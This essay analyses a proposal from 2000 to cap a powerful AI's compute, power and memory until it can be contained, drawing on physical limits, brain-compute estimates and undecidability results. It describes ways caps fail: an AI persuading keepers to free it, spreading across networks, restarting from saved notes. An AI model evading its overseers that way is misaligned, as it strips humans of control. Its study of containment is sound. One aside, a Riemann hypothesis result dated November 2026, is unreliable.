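# Capping a powerful AI's resources until it can be contained: physical, mathematical and practical feasibility

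## The proposal to cap an AI's resources

A resource cap is a fixed upper limit that people impose on the chips, memory, electrical power, running time or network capacity available to an artificial intelligence (AI). If engineers build a powerful AI before they know how to keep it safe, they can restrict it to a small amount of hardware while they work on safeguards. James Rogers proposed a short version of this plan on 2 October 2000 on Extropians, an internet mailing list. He reasoned that an AI has to obey physics and mathematics, and he saw no good argument that people could not control its growth. The premise about physics is hard to dispute, but the plan depends on much more than that, and the people who answered Rogers challenged its other assumptions.

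### The list and the Institute

The Extropians were technological optimists who expected great advances in computing power, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and human lifespan, which some hoped to extend indefinitely. Many were libertarians. Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Eliezer Yudkowsky were among the most influential participants on the list around 2000, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

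Yudkowsky had just helped to start an organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It dated from July 2000, by a note in Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), so it was less than three months old when Rogers wrote. By "singularity" Yudkowsky meant the point in history at which technology first produces an intelligence greater than the human kind. The Institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MIRI gives its founders as Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins and its original goal as speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. (It has since reversed course, and wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the problem of making such systems safe.)

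The Institute's staff wanted to build what they called a seed AI, an AI built to improve its own design. Each improvement might make the system better at finding the next one. If that loop ran fast enough, it would lead to a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours or weeks.

Not everyone on the list liked this prospect. In September 2000, in a thread headed *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Eugene Leitl (2000) argued that any AI on the global network is one step from being entirely uncontained, and that a runaway AI would probably destroy the whole biosphere as a side effect of its activities. Yudkowsky said he was confused. As far as he could tell, Leitl expected disaster from seed AI, nanotechnology and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer). A new thread, "Let's hear Eugene's ideas", discussed what Leitl would do instead, and Rogers joined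 the discussion there.

### What Rogers proposed

In *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, Rogers (2000) did not claim to speak for Leitl but thought he understood Leitl's worry. Most AI plans Rogers had seen dealt with development and neglected deployment, to a degree he considered grossly negligent. He thought researchers talked as if they would flip a switch and the universe would change. He wanted them to run deployment like a military operation, with many contingency plans for when something went wrong.

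Rogers then gave his own view, that a controlled and reasonably safe deployment is "possible, and certainly preferable". He wrote that he had seen no convincing argument that people cannot control an AI's growth. His reason was that the AI "has to obey the same laws of physics and mathematics as everyone else". This puts the burden of proof on the pessimists but does not show that people can control an AI's growth, so feasibility remains an open question.

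The proposal is one sentence long. If the "contingency technologies" are inadequate when somebody creates AI, the builders should "put hard resource constraints on the AI until contingencies are in place". He did not specify which resource to limit, how much of it to allow, or who would check.

Rogers expected the constrained AI to be extraordinarily useful even while running below its potential. He thought the existence of a working AI, together with the technology it could help develop early on, would attract enough money to pay for the safeguards. The only safeguard he named was a programme for getting people off the Earth and preferably out of its neighbourhood altogether. He wanted to be watching from a very safe distance before anyone released an unconstrained AI on the planet. He therefore meant to lift the cap once people were far enough from the AI, rather than once they had a better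 way to control it.

### How the Institute and others answered

Brian Atkins (2000) replied in the same thread that day as the Institute's director. He denied that the Institute planned any careless deployment. He also thought Rogers's timetable was hopeless. He expected that within twenty years at most, hackers and scientists everywhere would be building AIs with no "Turing Police" to track them down, and that nobody would have moved into space by then. He asked whether Rogers had any realistic ideas.

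Rogers did not want a Turing Police either. In a second message, he called regulation a fruitless strategy and said he opposed it on principle. He therefore meant a cap that a careful developer puts on its own machine. Such a voluntary cap is hard to reconcile with the AI arms race he described as plausible in the same message, in which each government would expand its AI as fast as it could while still, in theory, controlling it.

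Much of the disagreement was about how fast AI would advance. Rogers expected relatively slow growth and saw no reason why a superintelligent system should appear overnight. Hal Finney (2000) agreed in the same thread. He argued that people of ordinary intelligence had evidently failed to work out how to build AI, so self-improvement could not take off until humans had built something smarter than themselves by their own efforts. Progress to that point, he thought, would be slow and public. Brian Atkins (2000) replied that he agreed only "Up to a point" and asked for a plan in case these reassuring assumptions turned out wrong. Three weeks later, in a thread on *'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he considered a very rapid rise more likely, and that even people who doubted it should design for it.

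A cap is much harder to set if the AI improves quickly. If the system improves over years, its operators can set a rough limit, watch what happens and tighten it. In a hard takeoff they get no second attempt, so the limit has to be right when they switch the system on.

When another list member asked about an off switch, Brian Atkins (2000) of the Institute answered, in a November thread headed *Humor*, that the current plans did not include one and that the aim was to reduce every possible risk before hitting the "on switch". The Institute's published position differed from Rogers's. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), published in June 2001, told designers to assume that nobody can constrain an AI by force, to avoid any solution that depends on its limited intelligence, and to give it benevolent goals. It also included a temporary slowdown, called "controlled ascent", with which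 a mature AI would cooperate.

Samantha Atkins (2000), replying to Rogers in the same thread, preferred thousands of small steps to either a cap or a sudden release. At each step, people would have to show that the result was a net benefit to all and safe enough to permit the next.

### What a cap acts on

Rogers wrote about "resources" in general. For today's AI, the main resource is compute, the amount of computing work available to a system. Engineers measure it either as a total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) or as a rate, in FLOP per second.

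Developers use compute both to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a large body of data until its outputs improve. Running the model applies the finished parameters to new inputs to get answers, and each copy uses compute every time it does this. A cap on training limits how capable a model the developer can produce, while a cap on running limits how many copies can work at once, how fast they work, and how long each can spend on a problem. Training and running would be hard to separate in a seed AI of the kind the Institute imagined, because such a system keeps changing itself while it works.

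Hardware is only part of what determines ability. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a system gets from a given amount of compute, and it rises when somebody finds a better method. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A hardware cap of the sort Rogers described limits how many operations an AI can run per second, but not how efficiently it uses them. Suppose an operator allows an AI 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the AI or its programmers then find a method that gets the same results from a tenth of the operations. The system can now do work that would previously have taken 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, though the hardware still runs at 10¹⁵. To hold effective compute steady, the operator would have to remove nine tenths of the chips.

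Containment means keeping an AI's effects on the world within limits its operators have set, whereas a cap limits the resources the AI can use. An AI can have one without the other. A weak program with an open internet connection is capped but not contained, and a vast one in a sealed vault is contained for as long as the vault holds, even without a cap. Rogers was betting that a tight enough cap would make containment manageable.

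### Five claims in one proposal

Rogers ran several claims together. His plan works only if all of these are true:

1. A limit exists in principle to what an AI can do with finite hardware, energy and time.
2. Its operators can set a cap low enough to keep it short of dangerous ability.
3. They can enforce that cap, against the AI and against anyone who might supply it with more.
4. An AI under such a cap is worth having.
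5. The cap can last until the safeguards are ready.

The appeal to physics and mathematics supports only the claim that a limit exists, not that operators can control an AI. Physics does help Rogers's case in one way, because computation requires chips, power and time, which operators can cap. How far an AI's ability falls when they cut those inputs is a separate question.

A little notation shows the gap, if one is willing to treat ability as a single number. Let R be the resources under the cap. Let a(R) be what the present AI can do with them, and f(R) the most that any program whatever could do with them. Let U be the least ability that makes the AI worth running and D the ability at which it becomes dangerous. Rogers needs an R for which

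U ≤ a(R) ≤ f(R) < D

Because a limit exists, f(R) is finite, but it could still be a million times larger than D. Either end of the chain is easy to satisfy alone. Switching the machine off keeps it below any danger level, and giving it a whole data centre may well make it useful. It is harder to find one R that does both, and no law of nature guarantees that one exists.

Leitl (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, thought a cap could at least be set low enough to be safe. He wrote that below some threshold of memory and processing speed, even provably optimal software will not go beyond human scale. This is a strong claim because it covers every future improvement in software. He did not give a figure for the threshold, but Yudkowsky's figures from 2001 suggest how far above it the physical limit may lie. Yudkowsky put the human brain at around 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a hypothetical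 one-kilogram mechanical computer with molecular-sized parts at 10²¹. That machine would break no physical law and would have ten thousand times the brain's raw capacity.

Even a severe cut may not be enough. In his September message, Leitl asked his opponent to imagine a mind running a million times faster than a human one, which would live through almost three thousand years in a day. If it lost 99.9 per cent of its hardware and its speed fell in proportion, it would still get about two years and nine months of thinking done each day.

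Enforcing a cap raises different problems. Leitl was confident that the internet as a whole had enough capacity for a superhuman AI, even if each computer on it was small, and concluded that people would have to secure the networks against self-spreading programs. Capping one machine achieves little if the AI can reach many others. A sufficiently clever AI might also talk its keepers into letting it out, as Dan Fabulich (2000) objected in reply to Rogers in the thread.

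Fabulich also saw that isolating an AI to make it safer makes it less useful. If you deny the AI every means of communicating with the outside world, he wrote, you have built "a giant space heater". Leitl had made the same point with the example of a prisoner who works in a salt mine and can cause a catastrophe by touching one grain of salt. If he is kept from the salt, he cannot do the work, and there is no reason to keep him. This is a problem for Rogers because his plan needs an AI that earns money, so its designs and discoveries have to leave the building and somebody has to act on them.

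The cap must hold until the slowest safeguard is ready, which in Rogers's version means until people can live sustainably a long way from Earth. Throughout that period, better algorithms keep increasing what the permitted hardware can do, and rival projects may run without any cap. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, a purely illustrative rate, a cap left unchanged for ten years would end up permitting about a thousand times the effective compute it began with. The operators could keep lowering the hardware limit to compensate, or set it very low at the outset. But a tighter cap makes the AI less useful, so it brings in less money for the safeguards and the cap has to last longer.

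## What physical law limits

Rogers's appeal to physics is useful to an operator only if it includes a numerical limit. Physicists have derived several limits on computation from basic laws, and comparing these with real chips and the human brain shows roughly how high the limits are.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

The limit that bears most directly on a power cap comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that a computer must release energy whenever it erases information. To erase one bit (a single 0 or 1), it has to give off at least

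E = kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why erasing a bit produces heat. In an isolated physical system, two different states never merge into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it goes to another part of the memory, the computer has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it increases their disorder, and the computer gives off heat as a result.

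Ordinary arithmetic routinely erases bits. A chip that adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, no longer has the two numbers it started with. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates that an operation that turns two n-bit numbers into one erases at least n bits. Today's most efficient multiplier designs erase about 8n² bits, because they also discard intermediate results.

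A budget of 700 watts, or 700 joules a second, therefore allows

700 ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²³ bit erasures per second

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) report in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip for AI, draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. How far it is from Landauer's limit depends heavily on how many erasures one assumes per operation.

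| Assumption about a 16-bit operation | Bits erased per operation | Ceiling at 700 watts (FLOP/s) | Headroom above the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip erases only what the result cannot hold | 16 | 1.5 × 10²² | 15 million times |
| The chip uses the best current multiplier design (8n²) | 2,048 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 120,000 times |
| Every transistor that switches erases one bit | about 15,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 16,000 times |

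The bottom row is the closest to how the H100 works. The chip has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. Ho and colleagues calculate that this amounts to about 148,000 transistors per operation. Roughly a tenth of the transistors switch in a typical cycle.

Newer chips have used up some of this headroom. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, uses a figure of 10¹³ operations per joule for early 2025, about seven times better than the H100. It assumes ten bit erasures per 8-bit operation, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times the early-2025 figure.

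Engineers will probably run out of ways to improve the current kind of silicon chip long before that. A transistor that held its bit with only the minimum energy would lose it to thermal noise, so a reliable one needs ten to a hundred times as much. The chip also uses energy to charge the wires between its transistors. Accounting for both, Ho and colleagues estimate an even chance that conventional chips stop improving before they are about 200 times as efficient as the H100. A chip that reached that level would perform about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second on 700 watts.

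The unit used for a cap therefore matters. An operator who allows an AI one particular chip knows how many operations it can perform, because no program can make the circuits run faster than their design permits. If the operator instead allows it 700 watts and lets it choose or design the chips, the operator may unintentionally allow 200 times as much computation.

### Reversible computing and the speed limit

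Landauer's bound sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but a computer can in principle avoid erasing any. A calculation is reversible if its output always determines its input. Addition becomes reversible if the machine keeps one of the two original numbers along with the sum. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps, so no law sets a minimum energy for computing itself.

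A reversible machine has to store its intermediate results and later run the calculation backwards to clear them, which takes extra time and memory. Carlsmith understands these overheads to be fairly modest. Building the hardware is harder. An ordinary AI chip of 2020 used about a billion times as much energy per operation as Landauer's limit, the minimum needed to erase one bit, and a reversible machine would have to use less than that limit. Michael Frank, who works on such machines, told Carlsmith that the biggest obstacle is the trade-off between energy efficiency and speed. Engineers have built small reversible circuits that save considerable energy, but any real computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which uses at least the Landauer minimum each time.

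Capping an AI's power very effectively limits how many operations it can perform on conventional chips. The limit isn't strict, though, because an AI good enough at engineering to build reversible hardware could perform more operations with the same power. Operators can prevent this by controlling which hardware the AI uses.

A reversible computer still has a maximum speed. In quantum mechanics, a system needs a certain time to change from one state into another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this time is at least h/4E, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. Over a long sequence of different states the greatest rate is half that:

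operations per second ≤ 2E/h

One joule therefore supports at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) still treats this limit as fundamental and identifies every system that can reach it, which is a very restricted class.

Lloyd used this result to calculate the maximum speed of an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He counted single bit flips, which can occur at the faster rate of 4E/h, and set E equal to the whole energy of the laptop's mass, mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. This laptop could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on a memory of about 10³¹ bits. Dividing the energy among more circuits doesn't change the total, because if a thousand circuits share it equally, each runs at a thousandth of the speed.

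Nobody will build this laptop, because using all its energy would mean turning its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors alone would require a throughput of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores bits on its atomic nuclei, he gives a lower figure of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, which is still 10²⁵ times the speed of an H100.

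This bound on computing speed depends on the energy a machine contains, which has little to do with the electricity it draws. A kilogram of hardware contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules whether its operators supply 700 watts or none. The limit therefore applies to every machine, but it is far too high to serve as a safeguard.

### Finite transistors and Leitl's threshold

Rogers made a more practical argument in May 2001, when another member of the list doubted that silicon would ever be enough for AI and hoped for hardware that can rewire itself. Rogers replied that a finite number of transistors provides only limited computing power, whether or not the chip can change its own circuits. A flexible chip also has overhead that a fixed one avoids. He expected well-designed machines of either kind, built with the same technology, to perform within a factor of ten of each other.

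The H100's transistors can switch at most about 1.5 × 10²⁰ times a second in total, which limits how much arithmetic the chip can do, whatever software it runs. Ho and colleagues estimate that such a chip uses roughly ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier would need. An AI that redesigned the chip with the same transistors might recover some of that factor of ten, but it could not gain a factor of a million.

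However, the argument does not establish a limit on intelligence, because it does not limit algorithmic efficiency. In the same message, Rogers wrote that an AI is an AI even on hardware too slow to make it useful. On that view, a cap makes an AI slower but not less intelligent, and a slow AI can still finish dangerous work if its operators leave it running long enough.

Anyone setting a cap needs to know Leitl's threshold, the level of memory and speed below which even optimal software stays within human scale. Such a threshold must exist, since a program limited to a few thousand bits cannot store what a person knows.

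It is harder to say where the threshold lies. Three days later Leitl described the machine he thought an ambitious researcher should buy: a thousand signal-processing chips in a large tower case, with a gigabyte of memory and a power draw of two to five kilowatts. It would simulate a billion simple cells and update each about a hundred times a second, for a total of 10¹¹ updates a second. Leitl did not regard Yudkowsky as a worry as long as he was not breeding a superintelligence on hardware "way beyond" this class. One H100 performs ten thousand times as many arithmetic operations a second as that tower would have performed updates. Operations and updates are not equivalent, but a single chip is now clearly much closer to the hardware that worried him.

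### What the brain shows

The human brain, the only machine known to perform at human level across the full range of tasks, uses about 20 watts. A 700-watt budget could power 35 brains, so no law of physics keeps a 700-watt machine below human level. This conclusion does not depend on how brains compute.

Setting a cap in FLOP per second requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does, which is much less certain. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. The method he trusted most starts by counting the signals that reach the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a signal every 1 to 10 seconds, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, including what the brain learns from it, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷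 FLOP per second.

The figure could be too low. If the computer has to update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a signal arrives, it needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second even at one operation per update. One neural network model of a single nerve cell takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, and at that rate the brain's 10¹¹ cells would need 10²¹.

Carlsmith checked the range by comparing part of the visual cortex with image-recognition software and scaling up. He got between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷, though he admits he more or less made up some of the inputs.

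Carlsmith also used Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to estimate how much computation would match the brain's. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, or about 10²¹ operations on 8-bit numbers. But the bound limits only how many bits the brain erases. The brain may not compute by anything like chip arithmetic, so a chip could in principle need more operations to do the same job. Carlsmith gave more weight to the inefficiency of the brain's parts. One nerve impulse uses more than ten billion times the energy of a minimal erasure, so the brain seems unlikely to get more than one operation's worth of useful work from each erasure its energy would allow.

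He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under one in ten, and stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

Other published estimates vary more widely. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three 2008 estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for simulating a brain at increasing levels of detail: 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOPS. It also reports a 2018 estimate by Eric Drexler of less than 10¹⁵ FLOPS, based on comparisons between AI systems and the brain at particular tasks. The lower estimates are more relevant to a cap, because a program that does the same work as a brain needs far less computing than a copy of the brain's biology. More recent work has stayed near the middle. Forethought puts the computing in a human's lifetime of learning at 10²⁴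 FLOP, which is equivalent to about thirty years at 10¹⁵ FLOPS.

These numbers estimate how much computing is enough for human-level performance, but a safe cap depends on how little could be enough, and no one has published a credible lower bound. Carlsmith says his methods do not give the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's. If 10¹⁵ is enough, then Leitl's threshold is at or below 10¹⁵, and it could be far below. Evolution had to build brains from living cells, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the best possible algorithms are probably far more efficient.

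Carlsmith's estimates all assume that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough, and he notes that these are often the real bottleneck. A cap on memory, which Leitl's definition allows, might therefore limit a machine sooner than a cap on arithmetic. But programmers can sometimes make up for limited memory with extra arithmetic. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain and could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, he had the computer recalculate them at every step.

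### Counting human equivalents

With these estimates an operator can translate a cap into a rough amount of labour:

human-equivalent workers = capped FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s per worker

Suppose the cap is 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which is about a thousand H100s. If one worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the cap allows 1,000 workers. In the table, the cap stays the same and only the estimate of compute per worker changes.

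| FLOP/s per worker | Where the figure comes from | Workers under a cap of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | His central figure | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of his range | 10 |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest figure | 1 |
| 10²¹ | Level Carlsmith thinks unlikely to be necessary | 0.001 |
| 10²⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom's highest figure | 0.0000001 |

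A result below one means a single worker who thinks slowly. At 0.001, a day's thought takes nearly three years. The same cap could therefore permit a large city's worth of researchers or one mind too slow to be useful, and even within Carlsmith's preferred range the result varies by a factor of 10,000. To be sure of allowing no more than one human equivalent, an operator would have to set the cap at 10¹³ FLOP/s or lower, which is a hundredth of one H100.

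The formula treats a thousand workers as a thousand separate people, though the operator could instead run one worker a thousand times faster if the program allows it. It doesn't measure quality, so a worker much cleverer than any human still counts as one worker. It also leaves out gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the resources each worker needs.

It also counts only the computing needed to run a trained AI. The computing needed for training can depend heavily on software. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, a machine performs the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human's lifetime of learning in under twelve days. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates, very roughly and partly from a forecast of future training runs, that language models need 100,000 times as much computing as people do to learn. The same machine would then take more than 3,000 years. So the same cap could make it impractical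 to train a human-level system with today's methods but easy with methods as efficient as the brain's.

Running a trained model takes much less computation. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, it produces. One with 100 billion parameters that writes ten tokens a second therefore performs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second, which is below the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Being able to write doesn't make such a model equivalent to a human, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the best models were already outscoring PhD-level experts on difficult science questions by early 2025. By Leitl's definition, the hardware that ran them is above the threshold for that kind of task, because a program on it has beaten human experts. Physics limits what those machines can do, but it gives no reason to think that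 a cap loose enough to run today's AI would keep it below human level.

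## What can be proved about a machine with bounded resources

Rogers wrote that an AI has to obey mathematics as well as physics. The best-known theorems, however, limit the people watching the AI, by restricting what anyone can predict about a program from its code. Some researchers have concluded that nobody can contain a very capable AI. The theorems are less of a problem for a resource cap than for most other kinds of control, because an operator can enforce a limit without predicting what the AI will do.

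### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which a given program will do. For example, a short program can search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and halt if it finds one. Until November 2026 nobody knew whether that program would ever stop.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. If such a procedure, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write a program Q that takes the text of any program P and checks whether P halts when given its own text. Q would then run forever if H reports that P halts, and stop if H reports that P runs forever. When Q receives its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports about it. H is therefore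 wrong about Q, so no such procedure can exist.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. So no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program correctly identifies primes, or whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied these results to AI. They considered a program R that receives data D about the state of the world and can act on the world in response. To contain R in their sense, its operators need a test, Harm(R, D), that reports whether running R on D will harm people. The operators block the run if the answer is yes and allow it if the answer is no. The proof that no such test exists goes as follows:

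1. Suppose Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input, and always does so in a finite time.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I with no connection to the outside world. If that run ever finishes, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I. If T never halts, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
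4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts on I.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this argument to superintelligence by assuming that the machine can run any program on any input and can take at least one harmful action. A test that worked for the machine would then have to work for all programs.

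Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues concluded in 2016 that containment is impossible in principle. In the 2021 journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, they narrowed this to "total containment" and added that, in the best case, people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. The Max Planck Society gave its press release a much less careful title, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

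The proof is sound, but it rules out only containment that blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one. An operator who accepts false alarms can use a checker that approves a program only after finding a proof that it is safe. Turing's result implies that this checker will reject some harmless programs, but it will never approve a harmful one.

A resource cap is even cruder, because it limits harmful and harmless runs alike. Alfonseca and colleagues list it among the control methods that Nick Bostrom collected in 2014, under the name "stunting", which means running the AI on inferior hardware or data. Their proof does not show that stunting fails.

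### Programs built to be checked

Within weeks of the journal version, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers need to know about the particular program they have written. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that nobody can fully control an advanced AI, but even it accepts that people can verify a noughts-and-crosses program from its source code.

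Alfonseca and colleagues had expected this reply. They wrote that verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs, and that a superintelligence restricted in that way could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER answered that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones they carry out.

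This answer is harder to rely on for a seed AI, which keeps rewriting itself. It runs programs that its builders never examined, and a proof about the first version may not hold for the second. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a small set of components that provably have the desired property, and allowing only operations that provably preserve it. The infinite family of systems that could be built this way would all have the property. A seed AI restricted to those operations could improve itself without invalidating the proof.

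Nobody has shown that a highly capable AI can be built from proven parts. Developers create today's models by training a mass of numbers on data, not by assembling proven parts. Melo and colleagues say that they restate established theorems and add no experimental evidence.

### Finite memory and step counters

Turing's theorem assumes a machine with unlimited memory and time, and some very short programs would use enormous amounts of both. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with "busy beavers", the programs that write the most symbols of any program their size before stopping. In 2010, Pavel Kropitz found a program with only six internal states that stops after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, having written more than 10¹⁸²⁶⁷ symbols. No physical computer could run it to the end, since even Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would have a memory of only about 10³¹ bits.

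A machine with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states. If it is deterministic and receives no input, its present state determines everything it does afterwards. Once it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same sequence forever. Such a machine therefore either halts within 2ⁿ steps or never halts. An overseer can find out which by running a copy and counting the steps, so the halting problem is solvable for real computers.

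The solution is useless in practice. A machine with 100 bits of memory has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states. An overseer who could step through 10¹⁵ of them a second, the rate at which an H100 does simple arithmetic, would need 40 million years. The tower computer Leitl described in 2001 had a gigabyte of memory, so the number of its possible states is about 2.4 billion digits long. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable size, but stepping through that many states would still take the same overseer 38 years.

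An operator can easily get a better result by fitting a counter that cuts the machine off after N steps. The machine then halts by step N, whatever program it is running. Kropitz's program, for example, would run until the counter reached N and then stop. This doesn't conflict with Turing's theorem, which is about predicting whether a program will stop by itself. The counter works without any such prediction.

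Companies that run language models already cap the number of tokens in each answer, because a model normally ends its answer by producing a special marker and there is no guarantee that it ever will. Melo and colleagues point out that this limit is easy to undo by accident. An AI agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and feeds each output back in, so it may run forever even though every call halts. The limit therefore also has to cover the outer loop, every copy and every restart, since a system that can save its notes can resume where it stopped.

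### Why a cap cannot guarantee harmless output

An operator can guarantee that an AI stays within its allowance of memory, power or network traffic, much as the operator can guarantee that it stops. Each is a physical quantity that a device outside the AI can measure and cut off. A machine with 64 gigabytes of memory cannot store 65, and a circuit breaker trips at the same current whatever the software does. Rice's theorem does not rule out these guarantees, because it concerns what a program computes, and the devices respond only to how much of a resource it uses.

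Capping an AI's computing steps and output length doesn't by itself rule out harm if the AI can still produce any output that people act on. A thousand characters of text could be a recipe for bread or for a nerve agent, and an AI could use the same number of steps to write either. The harm also depends on who reads the text and what they do with it. A tight cap may well make harm less likely, because it reduces how much the AI can produce and how much work it can put into each answer.

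If somebody could write a program that correctly judged every output, enforcing its judgements would be simple. Melo and colleagues describe a system in which such a program checks each output, and a fixed harmless reply replaces any output it rejects. This works with any AI that is certain to halt, so a step counter is useful here too, because without one the AI might run forever without producing an output to check. The hard part is writing the judging program. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits. Young shows that even simplified versions of checking an AI's understanding of its instructions are NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that such problems have no efficient general solution.

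A cap on output comes closest to helping. If an AI may send only ten bits, it has 1,024 possible messages, and its operators can review all of them in advance. Yampolskiy has proposed allowing only yes-or-no answers. Even then, a false "yes" when asked whether a drug is safe could kill people, and no limit on steps or bits would stop the AI from giving that answer.

### Checking an AI by running a copy

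An overseer with more computing power than the AI could try to predict what it will do by simulating it. If the AI runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the overseer at 10¹⁸, the overseer can reproduce a day of the AI's work in about 86 seconds, provided the simulation divides well among the overseer's chips. The overseer needs an exact copy of the program and its memory, the same inputs, and the same random numbers if the program uses any, but it doesn't need to understand the AI.

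The inputs are the main difficulty. An AI in a sealed room, working on a problem given at the start, receives no further inputs, so a copy will do exactly what the original does. But suppose it exchanges ten messages with people outside, and each reply could take any of 100 forms. There are then 10²⁰ possible conversations, and an overseer a thousand times as powerful can try only a thousand of them in the time the AI takes to have one. Operators who only want to read an output before anyone acts on it can hold it back without running a simulation. A copy is more useful for testing how the AI would behave in situations that haven't happened yet.

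A simulation of the AI also shows only what the machine itself will do. It can show that the AI will send a laboratory the design for a protein, but not what the protein will do in a human body. The Harm test in the proof would have to predict those effects too, so it would need a model of the people and the world that the AI affects. An overseer with a thousand times the AI's compute may still have far too little to run such a model.

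The extra hardware adds risk. A simulated AI is a running AI, so the operators have to contain the copy as carefully as the original. They have also installed a computer a thousand times larger than the cap allows, possibly in the same building. Melo and colleagues add that checking the overseer would require an even larger computer, and so on without end. This is less of a problem if the overseer is only a simple simulator, because engineers can check it as they would ordinary software.

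### Proving that the cap itself works

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets a written specification, usually with another program checking every step of the proof. A cap requires verifying only the meter, which is far simpler than the AI. Its specification might be that the power goes off after N steps and that no instruction available to the AI can reset the count. Proving this doesn't require understanding the AI's billions of parameters.

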